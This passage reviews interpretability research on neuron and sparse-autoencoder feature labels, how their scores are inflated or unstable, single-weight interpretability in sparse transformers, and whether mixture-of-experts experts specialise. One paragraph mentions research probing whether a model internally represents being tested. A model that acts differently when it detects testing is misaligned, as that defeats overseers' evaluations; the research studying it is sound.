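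The union could echo, which neither circuit could do alone, but it almost completely lost the ability to reverse. Another union, of the swap and reverse circuits, reached 33% on moving the first symbol to the end, compared with 7% and 0% for the separate circuits, but it got worse at both swapping and reversing.

These circuits therefore don't keep their separate functions when combined. Nothing about repeating and reversing suggests that together they should produce an echo. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit shifts the first one's activations towards those of another task the network can already do. The full network had learned to echo, so combining the circuits may have restored enough of the parts it uses for echoing. Adding random neurons to the repeat circuit, in place of the reverse circuit, would help show whether the reverse circuit itself matters.

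The result also depends on which circuit comes first, because neurons outside the union stay at their average values from that circuit's task. The experiment used one small network trained on artificial strings, so it provides little evidence about whether circuits in a large language model would behave the same way.

### Use before names

Before EMO, Qiu, Huang and Fu (2024) tried to use unlabelled groups of neurons in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned ordinary dense models as mixtures of experts without adding parameters. Their premise was that dense models already develop groups of neurons with different functions early in training, and that ordinary fine-tuning ignores them. Using the groups as experts gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning, including on data unlike the training data, and the method worked on models with up to 30 billion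 parameters. This shows that the groups are useful within the full model, which is weaker than EMO's claim that a small group can work without the others.

EMO's subsets show that a part can be useful and separable before anyone has named it. To get a subset for mathematics, a user runs a few mathematics questions and keeps the experts that the router ranks highest. In Wang and colleagues' tests, even one prompt with a few worked examples was enough. The user has to know the task but not what any of the experts does. The label "mathematics experts" only describes how the user selected them, and the same experts may also handle text unrelated to mathematics.

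## How is a label for a part tested, and how many parts pass?

A label for a part is useful only if it predicts something. If a neuron's label is "days of the week", the neuron should be active on a new sentence about Thursday and inactive on one about Philadelphia. GPT-4 gave this label to a neuron in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, and the label scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on the standard test. However, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found that the neuron was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and that it was also active on a sentence about Philadelphia.

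### Describe, then predict

Hundreds of thousands of parts are too many to label by hand, so language models write and test the labels. One model reads the texts on which a part is most active and writes a short description. Another model, given only the description, predicts where the part will be active in new texts. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the part's actual activations. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this procedure in 2023 and used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

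*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) defines and compares several forms the prediction can take. In simulation, the scoring model predicts the part's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, it predicts whether a whole passage activates the part. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the description. Guessing scores 0 in simulation and 0.5 in the other two.

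In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons, then used only the description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron (half did). It was right 56.5% of the time for an ordinary dense model, hardly better than guessing, and 86.6% of the time for a model that lets only a few neurons be active at once. A dense model as wide as the sparse one reached 66.7%, so most of the improvement comes from limiting activity rather than from having more neurons.

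A score of 86.6% shows that the descriptions carry a lot of information about when the neurons are active, but it doesn't measure how the weights produce that activity or how the activity affects the output. A description could also score well by naming a property that usually occurs with the one the neuron tracks. In a newer method, one model turns an activation into English and another turns the English back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) similarly argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an internal state and still be wrong about what the state does.

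### How easy tests inflate the scores

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the labels that had scored 0.8 or more, which only 0.6% of labels had done. For each label, they generated sentences containing things it covers and searched a large collection of text for other sentences that activated the neuron. The neurons were active in 64% of the cases where their labels implied they should be, and the labels covered only 50% of the cases where the neurons were active.

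The original scores were so much better because each came from just ten passages, the five on which the neuron was most active and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the error affects the score only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

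The choice of passages can even reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the activations of GPT-2 Small. In 91.3% of the passages that activated a feature, the most active token was exactly in the middle, because the software had cut the passages that way. A rule that ignored the label scored 0.979 by checking only whether the middle token was marked, while language models that read the labels scored 0.838. However, Chen had to reconstruct some of the marks. If the marks in the inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models.

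The language models showed no sign of using this shortcut, although few test items could have revealed it. The labels also contain information about the features. On ordinary passages without the shortcut, one scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 using the correct labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels between features. But a score is hard to interpret until we know how high a method could score without reading the label.

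Scores for individual features are also unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly while changing the passages, the model that wrote the labels, or the labels' wording. In one small model, drawing different passages from the same collection accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. On most measures, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as they would by chance. Averages over many features were fairly steady, so the problem is worst for someone relying on one particular label.

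### Labels as claims about causes

An overseer who finds a part labelled "years" will probably assume that the model uses it to handle years. Huang and colleagues tested claims like this by swapping activations between prompts. If a group of neurons carries the year, the model should answer 2001 when it is given the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with those neurons set to their values for the year 2000. The researchers ran tests of this kind on tasks such as converting units, changing verb tense and naming capital cities.

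On most tasks, neurons selected by their labels changed the answer about as rarely as random neurons did. Neurons selected because their activity closely followed the relevant tokens had much larger effects. The model therefore contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels were a poor guide to them. The effects came from changing groups of neurons, often hundreds at a time, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

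Features from sparse autoencoders can have the same problem. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that responds strongly to the word "primary". When the researchers steered the model by artificially strengthening this feature as it wrote, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines a feature that seemed to deserve the label "AI self-disclaimer", because the texts that activate it most contained phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Disclaimers became rarer when the feature was suppressed, as expected if it causes them, but they also became rarer when it was strengthened, which should not happen.

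One remedy is to write labels from a part's effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) does this by recording which tokens a model favours when a feature is stronger. These labels described the features' effects better than labels written from inputs did, and labels written from both inputs and effects did best on tests of each.

A label can still be wrong even when an intervention has the predicted effect. Anthropic researchers used the method that Šekrst and Geld criticise to look for signs that a model believes it is being tested. Steering the model and making the prompts more realistic both moved the measure in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld object that both results would also have occurred if the internal state represented only that a prompt looked artificial.

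### A test for single weights

Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim (July 2026) made ablation part of the test. In their study, whose conference version is *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, they examine when a single weight matters to the model's predictions. A weight matters only if removing it changes the output, whereas a neuron can be active without affecting anything.

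The program runs the model on a collection of text, once with the weight in place and once with it set to zero, and uses the KL divergence to find the tokens where the predictions change. It keeps the most affected tokens, which together account for 90% of the total change. A language model reads these tokens in context and writes 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short piece of Python code that returns true or false at each token and can look up to eight tokens away. The program keeps the rule with the best score.

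To score a rule, the program first leaves the weight on only where the rule is true, and then only where it is false. The losses might be as follows.

| Where the weight is on | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2.700 |
| Nowhere | 2.710 |
| Only where the rule is true | 2.702 |
| Only where the rule is false | 2.709 |

Removing the weight costs 0.010. Restoring it where the rule is true leaves a cost of 0.002:

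recovery = 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8

Restoring it everywhere else leaves a cost of 0.009:

inverse = 1 − 0.009/0.010 = 0.1

A good rule has a high recovery, because it includes the places where the weight matters, and a low inverse, because it misses few of them. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. Here the two values are 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75.

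A passing rule must also be true at no more than half of all tokens, a coverage of at most 0.5. Otherwise a rule that is always true would get a perfect score, since restoring the weight everywhere recovers everything and restoring it nowhere recovers nothing. The limit also stops random rules from passing, because a random rule within it has an expected score of at most 0.5. For example, a rule that is true at a random 40% of tokens would have a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse of about 0.6, for a score of about 0.4.

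For one weight in the sparse Python model of Gao and colleagues, the rule is that the current word is "import" or "from". This rule works very well, with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0. Weightpedia, a reference that the interpretability website Neuronpedia recommends, collects interpretations of individual weights from this model.

### How many weights pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested nonzero weights from two sparse and two dense transformers. A rule chosen as the best of 100 may score well partly by luck, so the results on the text that suggested the rules are too optimistic. On new text, the rules for sparse models kept most of their recovery, while those for dense models lost more. The researchers also scored every rule on ten separate samples of new text. A weight passes robustly only if its score is above the pass mark and clearly above the score an uninterpretable weight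 would get.

| Model | Pass on new text | Pass robustly |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, trained on varied text | 5% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the best comparison because they have the same architecture. In these models, sparsity raises the robust rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. The Python model's 15% may be partly due to code having many fixed keywords and symbols, which suit simple rules.

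Repeated sampling lowers the dense models' rates most because their scores depend heavily on which text the researchers use. In the sparse models, about 85 to 90% of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between weights. In Pythia-70m the figure is 47%, and the rest is sampling noise.

The full study's abstract gives a pass rate of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which matches neither column. This range is higher than the robust range of 9.6 to 15% because it uses a looser standard, counting weights whose rules work on new text. The conference abstract appears to use the same looser standard but gives 17 to 35%. A change in procedure could easily produce a difference of that size, since changing which language model wrote the rules moved the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger language models finding more rules that worked. The four models ranked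 in the same order whichever language model wrote the rules, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

### The weights that fail

Many weights fail because their effect is too small to measure. Removing a weight typically changes the average loss by anywhere from a thousandth to less than a millionth, and at the bottom of that range numerical noise hides any pattern. Dense models have few weights with large effects. Some tiny weights may have no purpose. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers report that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. They suspect these were interference weights, a side effect of storing features in superposition.

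Other weights may have a clear role that the rules can't express. One weight in the Python model stops the model from closing a string too early. When rules could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could use tokens up to eight positions back, the score rose to 0.83. Even then, the rules can't capture a property such as "refers to a person", so some weights fail the test only because the rules are too limited.

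A weight can pass the test without having a single meaning, because the code for a rule can list any tokens. If a weight matters equally at commas and at digits, a rule for either alone has a recovery of 0.5 and fails, but the rule "comma or digit" would pass. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's example from Pythia-70m is a similar list, with a backslash, an opening brace, a full stop, a quotation mark and a comma grouped under the name "technical and structured delimiters".

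Rules for single weights can still show what a label for the whole neuron leaves out. One neuron in the sparse story model is most active on verbs such as "whispered" and "announced", so the obvious label is "verbs of speech". It has 86 nonzero input weights, of which 66 had effects too small to analyse. Six of the other 20 raise its activity on verbs of speech, while three lower it on similar words such as "thought" and "believed". The rest respond to punctuation, to words like "would", or to specific words, although some of their rules did not reach the pass mark. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

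### Good labels for networks that learned nothing

A high label score does not show that a method has found something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on these randomized models. In the larger models, fuzzing scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random encoding every time it appeared.

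The labels for the random networks may well be correct. Even without training, a network turns different words into different activations, so a feature can respond to one word. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while features of trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. A label such as "the word 'percent'" can therefore be accurate without describing anything the network learned in training.

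The result doesn't extend to every method. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's own dimensions, without an autoencoder. An open-ended search found no coherent features among 200 candidates in randomly initialised versions of two models. In a third model, also randomly initialised, it found only an incoherent group containing "widely", "installed" and "adding".

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They gave each feature a random direction and let training move it only slightly. Labels for these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. The random versions also did as well as normal ones (0.73 against 0.72) on a causal test, which checks whether an edit can, for example, change the network's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan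 without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

These features were not completely random. Each had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction, which still allowed up to 0.6 of its length to lie in a learned direction. When the researchers instead fixed at random which patterns activate each feature, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Shi and colleagues also describe a test on the circuit for the task with two names, in which a random control did markedly worse than trained autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on autoencoders. Still, a label score of 0.90 is much less impressive when a nearly random method gets 0.87.

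### Different runs, different parts

Sparse autoencoders start from random values, and different starting values can produce different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares the features of paired autoencoders that differed only in those values. In a small Pythia model, 42% of the features had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders were larger.

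Labels for features without a counterpart scored lower on average, but some scored very well. One feature responded to "the" and other common words in formal and legal language, and its label scored 0.91. The best match in the other run was a feature for punctuation and short connecting words, with a score of 0.46. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder might never have known that the first feature existed.

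A later study suggests that the features that vary between runs matter less to the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. Most reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly made up for the unstable features being active less often.

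The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same set of directions each time, so they were not simply noise. Two people can describe the same flat field with different pairs of axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west, and neither pair is more correct. If an autoencoder's features are arbitrary in the same way, people can label the parts from one run accurately even though the next run won't contain those parts.

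Given only a feature's label, GPT-5 could predict with 88% accuracy whether the feature was stable. Labels for unstable features more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while labels for stable features more often mentioned phrases and groups of related meanings.

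## What do the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise in?

A mixture-of-experts model would waste memory if all its experts learned the same thing, so engineers want the experts to divide the work. EMO's experts form groups by subject because its training makes the tokens in a document share a pool of experts. In 2026, three teams studied standard models, which have no such rule, and reached conclusions that seem incompatible. One team found that the choice of experts often doesn't match anything a reader would notice in the text. Another found that most experts have a narrow job that can be described in one sentence. A third found that each expert handles a mix of unrelated things.

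### Similar activations get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the simplicity of the router. It only multiplies a token's activations, h, by a matrix, P, to get the experts' scores, Ph. A fixed matrix can stretch a difference only so far, so two tokens with nearly the same activations must get nearly the same scores. Their first proposition puts a limit on the difference:

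‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ × ‖Π(h₁ − h₂)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h₁ − h₂)‖

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' scores. On the right, Π keeps only the main directions, where the activations for real text mostly lie, and I − Π keeps the rest. The distance between the scores is therefore at most the distance between the activations in the main directions, multiplied by the largest factor by which the router can stretch it, plus a remainder that is usually small. The proof splits the difference between the activations into these two parts and applies the triangle inequality.

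Tokens can get similar expert scores without having similar activations. Imagine a router with two experts and activations of three numbers, where the first number is one expert's score and the second is the other's. The tokens (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 9) are far apart, but both get scores of 3 and 1. In the middle layers of five models, Wang and colleagues found that pairs of tokens with similar activations had similar scores, while pairs with different activations only sometimes did. These results support the claim in the paper's abstract that similar activations are sufficient for similar expert use, but not its claim that they are necessary.

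One expert can be selected and another left out even when their scores are nearly equal. When the researchers deleted the minor directions from the activations, keeping 1,200 of 2,048, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

The proposition helps to explain why earlier studies found experts that favour certain subjects. Wang and colleagues compared 100 general web texts with 100 mathematical ones. Two texts from the same collection tended to have more similar activations than two from different collections, and texts with more similar activations tended to use more similar sets of experts. Context also affects which experts process a word. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the first layer sent the word "apple" to mostly the same experts in an everyday sentence as in one about programming, but the experts differed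 more in later layers.

On this account, finding out what the experts specialise in requires finding out what the activations represent, which is also an unsolved problem in ordinary models. But the proposition covers only the selection of experts, and two tokens that go to the same expert can activate different neurons inside it.

### What load balancing removes

The load-balancing penalty, which discourages uneven use of the experts, also affects what the router can respond to. Suppose every token in a batch has a common component that adds 2 to expert A's score and nothing to expert B's, while the differences between tokens shift the gap between the scores by at most 1. Expert A then scores higher for every token. The router can restore the balance by adding the same amount to both scores for the common component, so that its choice of expert depends only on the differences between tokens.

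Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of experts. They write each token's activations as h = μ + ξ, where μ is the component that all tokens share and ξ is the token's own deviation, which averages to zero over the batch. When the scores are small, the average probability that the router gives an expert is approximately

1/E + (the expert's score from μ − the average score from μ)/E,

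where E is the number of experts. Perfect balance requires the second term to be zero for every expert, so μ must add the same amount to every score. The proof uses a simplified penalty and ignores the rest of training, so a real router should only partly suppress the shared component.

This may explain why batch size matters. If a batch contains only mathematics, whatever marks the text as mathematical is part of the shared component, and the penalty pushes the router to ignore it. The next batch may share something else. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) compared balancing over small batches with balancing over the global batch, which combines many small ones. Global balancing let experts concentrate on particular domains and produced better models. It made each training step 5.8% slower, but adding a very weak small-batch penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6% with little loss of quality. EMO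 needed a similar change for the same reason.

The direct evidence for suppression is suggestive. The routers in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek V2 Lite, whose training included the penalty, respond weakly to the shared component. The routers in Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which balance the load without a penalty, don't show this pattern. Moonlight and DeepSeek V2 Lite are a good pair to compare because they have the same architecture, but Moonlight's developers also used a different optimiser, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the difference.

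### Three results that resist interpretation

Experts do not seem to specialise in topics. If they did, two solutions to the same mathematics problem should use much the same experts. Wang and colleagues ran solutions to 30 competition problems, written by 60 reasoning models, through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of the router's selections. When two different models had solved the same problem, about 60% of the experts on either solution's list were on both, and the overlap was about the same when one model had solved two different problems. Only repeated solutions to one problem by one model overlapped clearly more.

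Expert use therefore depends about equally on how a solution is written and which problem it solves. Some experts could still specialise in mathematics as a whole. All 30 problems come from the same competition, so even solutions to different problems share a subject, which could account for much of the 60%.

The researchers also tested whether the experts a model uses to read a prompt predict the ones it uses to answer. They gave Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, pairs of related requests. Some pairs asked about different concepts in the same style, some asked for the same concept in plain or mathematical language, and some asked for the solution to a problem in different languages. Within each pair, the model used nearly the same experts to read both prompts. When it answered, its expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the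 prompt phase predicted which would happen. Many earlier studies of specialisation used short test questions, so they would miss this divergence.

In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question as to read an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by how much the model used them on one handwritten paragraph, and predictions on prompts about four different topics got less than 10% worse. But removing the same experts did substantial damage once the text included the model's answer.

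Wang and colleagues suspect that these layers are already preparing the start of the answer, which for gpt-oss is nearly the same whatever the question. Removing the standard formatting around the prompt reduced the effect, which fits this explanation. ERNIE, a model without a separate reasoning phase, showed no comparable collapse, so the result may reflect gpt-oss more than mixture-of-experts models in general.

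### Experts with narrow jobs

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, are much more optimistic about interpreting experts. They first studied the neurons inside experts, comparing six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, such as "verb", "inside a fraction" and "function call". For each concept they trained probes, simple classifiers that try to detect the concept from activations. The number of neurons a probe needs suggests whether the concept has a dedicated neuron or is spread across dozens.

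Probes that used a single neuron were often nearly perfect on the mixture-of-experts models but did much worse on the dense models. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons. Probes also did better on models that run a smaller share of their experts. They scored lower on Mixtral, which runs 2 of its 8 experts at a time, than on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128.

Part of this advantage may arise because the researchers kept the best result from any expert in any layer, which gives a model with more neurons more chances of a good result. They tried to control for size by comparing OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, with a dense model of the same total size. But going by the published dimensions, OLMoE has about 1,050,000 neurons in its experts, while the dense model has about 350,000 in the corresponding layers. The probes on experts also used only tokens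 that the router had sent there, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

The researchers then labelled whole experts. They measured an expert's effect at each token by multiplying the size of its output by its router weight. An explainer model read 20 of the passages where this effect was largest, along with the next tokens that the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. A scorer model used the label to sort 10 other high-effect passages from 10 passages that belonged to other experts.

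The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that get a "yes"). A label needs both to be high to score well. The researchers labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of ERNIE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B many scored above 0.9.

The best-known example from Herbst and colleagues is an expert in OLMoE's last layer that makes closing brackets more likely in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Its label scored 1.0. Another expert completes the terminology of role-playing games. It mostly receives ordinary words such as "and" and "of", but makes words such as "dungeon" and "damage" more likely to follow. The researchers conclude from such cases that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks rather than broad subjects or particular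 tokens.

They also divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the tokens that each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters, which they take as evidence that experts don't specialise in broad subjects. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because differences tend to be larger with finer clusters whatever the experts do, and the coarse clusters are not subjects. One of the ten, for example, contains word stems such as "analys" and "synth".

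A misleading label can also score highly. The label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African" scored 0.88 for one OLMoE expert, but the researchers found that the expert responds to word fragments such as "iy" and "awa" and promotes similar-looking ones. The label describes where those fragments are common. Some other labels scored low because they were too narrow. The explainer labelled one expert as needing a preceding word such as "this" or "that", because 12 of its 20 passages had one. With that label, the scorer found only one of the ten true cases.

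### The causal check

To test whether the labels describe effects on the output, Herbst and colleagues chose ten experts at random from each of three OLMoE layers. For each label, a language model wrote 20 sentences in which the expert should promote a particular word. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should be active at the second "the" and promote "room". The researchers then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each contributed to the score of the predicted word. In most cases, the expert with the matching label ranked first or at least in the top eight. When the sentences were written for other experts, the router didn't select that expert in 80% of cases.

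Both thresholds are easy to meet. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so any expert that runs and raises the right word's score is in the top eight. An average expert is inactive for 87.5% of tokens, so being absent from 80% of unrelated sentences is unremarkable. The contrast with matching sentences matters more, because the same experts were consistently selected for those. This shows that the labels predict something about new text, but not that the model needs those experts, because the researchers calculated contributions without removing any expert. They recommend checking labels by ablation.

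### Experts as bundles of unrelated features

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) separates two hypotheses that people often confuse. A layer typically has between 8 and 128 experts, but text contains far more than 128 fine-grained categories, such as anatomy, surgical procedures or C++ preprocessor commands, so each expert must handle several. The domain specialisation hypothesis is that an expert's categories are related, so one expert might handle both anatomy and surgical procedures. The superposed specialisation hypothesis is that they are mostly unrelated, so one expert might handle anatomy and C++ preprocessor commands. It is named after superposition, in which unrelated features share the same neurons.

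Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated topics. One is that topics that rarely come up together, such as anatomy and C++, can share neurons with little interference. Anatomy and surgery often come up together, so an expert that handled both would have to keep them apart while both were active.

The other reason is load balancing. If a small batch contains mostly medical text, the load-balancing penalty pushes the router to spread the medical tokens over all the experts, so over many batches every expert gets some of every subject. *Demons in the Detail* supports this argument. It found that experts concentrated less on particular domains when the load was balanced within small batches than when it was balanced globally. But the argument looks weak for OLMoE, whose batches contain 4 million tokens and presumably cover many subjects, unless training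 balanced the load within smaller portions of each batch. OpenAI has not published the batch size for gpt-oss.

In the main experiment, the researchers found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that most strongly influenced whether the router selected each expert. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single domain, its 20 features should all be in one cluster. On average, each expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. Scattering 20 features at random over 50 equal clusters would fill about 16.6.

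The experts clearly don't specialise in one cluster each, but their features aren't random either. The averages are about a third of the way from chance towards a single cluster. They may be closer to chance than that, because clusters of unequal size would lower the figure of 16.6. However, the 50 clusters are narrow, and a broad domain such as medicine could easily fill several of them. The rule that each feature could belong to only one expert might also have separated related features. The test is therefore strong evidence against very narrow experts and weaker evidence against broad ones.

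Some experts respond to seemingly unrelated things. One is active both for C++ preprocessor commands and for herbs and spices. Another, in the middle of gpt-oss-20b, responds to injury words such as "bruised", programming and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

### Labels that list several things

If an expert responds to several unrelated things, a good label has to list them. Lasy and colleagues built RouterInterp to write such labels. For each expert, it selects the 45 features that best explain when the router chooses that expert. It then gives an explainer model passages where each feature is active, including some where the router chose the expert and some where it didn't. The explainer merges similar cases and describes the rest separately.

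The scorer then received 15 passages in which the router had selected the expert and 85 in which it hadn't, close to the real proportion of tokens that an expert gets. The table gives the average F1 scores.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Labels written from passages that use the expert | 0.42 | – |
| Labels written by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
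| A list of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Answering "yes" every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The usual headline comparison is 0.49 with features against 0.30 with a list of tokens, which is a weak baseline. Showing a language model ordinary passages already reaches 0.42, so the features add 0.07. In one version of RouterInterp on gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47 and recall 0.64, so more than half of the passages the scorer accepted were wrong. The labels are informative, but a reader couldn't rely on one to predict whether a given token will go to the expert.

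### Experts with a single neuron

A normal expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, so it has room for many unrelated jobs. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) studies experts of the smallest possible size, a single neuron. Each expert reads one direction and writes one, much like the rank-one pieces in parameter decomposition. The main models have eight layers with 1,024 experts each, or 8,192 in total.

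The researchers labelled each expert by reading the ten words that its write direction promotes most. About 15% of the experts had a single clear theme, such as European capitals or words like "before" and "after". Another 8% turned one kind of thing into another, for instance by adding endings to verb stems, and 12% promoted very common tokens and bits of formatting. The remaining 65% had a moderate mix of themes. A single write direction evidently doesn't guarantee a single meaning, although the paper describes such experts as monosemantic by construction. The researchers sorted the experts by their own reading of the lists, and they don't report reading lists for random directions as a comparison.

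Interventions support some of the clear labels. Steering the router towards an expert for time words roughly quadrupled the probability of those words in the median of 44 prompts. Blocking one expert for time words lowered their probability by 34%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Blocking the experts for number words and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts. The models have only about 80 million parameters and were trained on Wikipedia articles, so the 15% figure may not carry over to larger models with larger experts.

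### How much of the disagreement is real?

Herbst and colleagues report scores above 0.8 on OLMoE, while Lasy and colleagues report 0.31 for the same method on the same model. Much of the gap comes from the mix of true and false cases in the tests. For example, a label might lead the scorer to accept 80% of true cases and 20% of false ones. On a balanced test with ten of each, the scorer would accept eight true and two false cases, for an F1 of 0.80. With 15 true and 85 false cases, the same label would lead it to accept 12 true and 17 false ones, for an F1 of 0.55. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67 on the balanced test, so 0.8 is also less impressive than it sounds.

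The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in how the labels were tested. Lasy and colleagues told their scorer to reject matches that rested on a shared word alone. They also tested labels on any token that the router sends to an expert, whereas Herbst and colleagues used only tokens where the expert has its largest effects. An OLMoE expert receives one token in eight on average, and closing brackets in LaTeX make up far less of ordinary text than that. Herbst and colleagues note that their bracket expert receives all kinds of tokens, so its label can correctly describe the expert's largest effects while leaving out most of what it does.

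Selection and influence can come apart because the router's choice doesn't fix how much an expert adds. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured this in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A layer's output is the weighted sum of its experts' outputs, and a sparse autoencoder reads a feature by taking a weighted sum of that output. An active feature can therefore be divided exactly among the experts:

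feature = constant + the sum, over the running experts, of (router weight × the expert's output along the feature's direction)

In the layer they describe in most detail, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of it on average, although the largest router weight averaged only 23%. The expert that contributed least supplied 0.5%, compared with 7.4% for the smallest weight. Wang and colleagues found a 60% overlap by counting selected experts, which treats the largest and smallest contributors alike. Two solutions could therefore share 60% of their experts and still get most of their useful computation from different ones.

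Zhou and colleagues found that different kinds of text rely on different neurons, scattered across mixed experts. For a given kind of text, 13 to 23% of a layer's experts held 66 to 83% of the neurons that matter only for that kind. The router sent that kind of text to those experts more often than it sent other kinds, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. An expert can therefore be used more for one domain while still serving several. Task format also affects which neurons are important. Within the same category, the important neurons for multiple-choice questions and for written answers overlapped by only 35%, while those for two samples in the same format overlapped by more than 60%. If a study tests medicine with multiple-choice questions and code with programs, an expert that seems to specialise in medicine may instead specialise in multiple-choice questions.

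Models also differ, so one answer may not hold for all of them. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly experts respond to Hebrew and to English. In a Qwen model, 56% of experts responded preferentially to one of the languages, but in a Nemotron model only about a quarter did.

Even allowing for these differences in method, the studies disagree about whether the things a single expert does are related. Zhuo and colleagues found that most features come mainly from one or two experts, so they listed the features that each expert mainly supplies. They report that for most experts the descriptions of these features concentrate on a few themes. One expert mostly supplies features for Java code, another for web pages, and a third for geography and weather. These groupings are much more coherent than the mixture of bruises and diodes that Lasy and colleagues describe.

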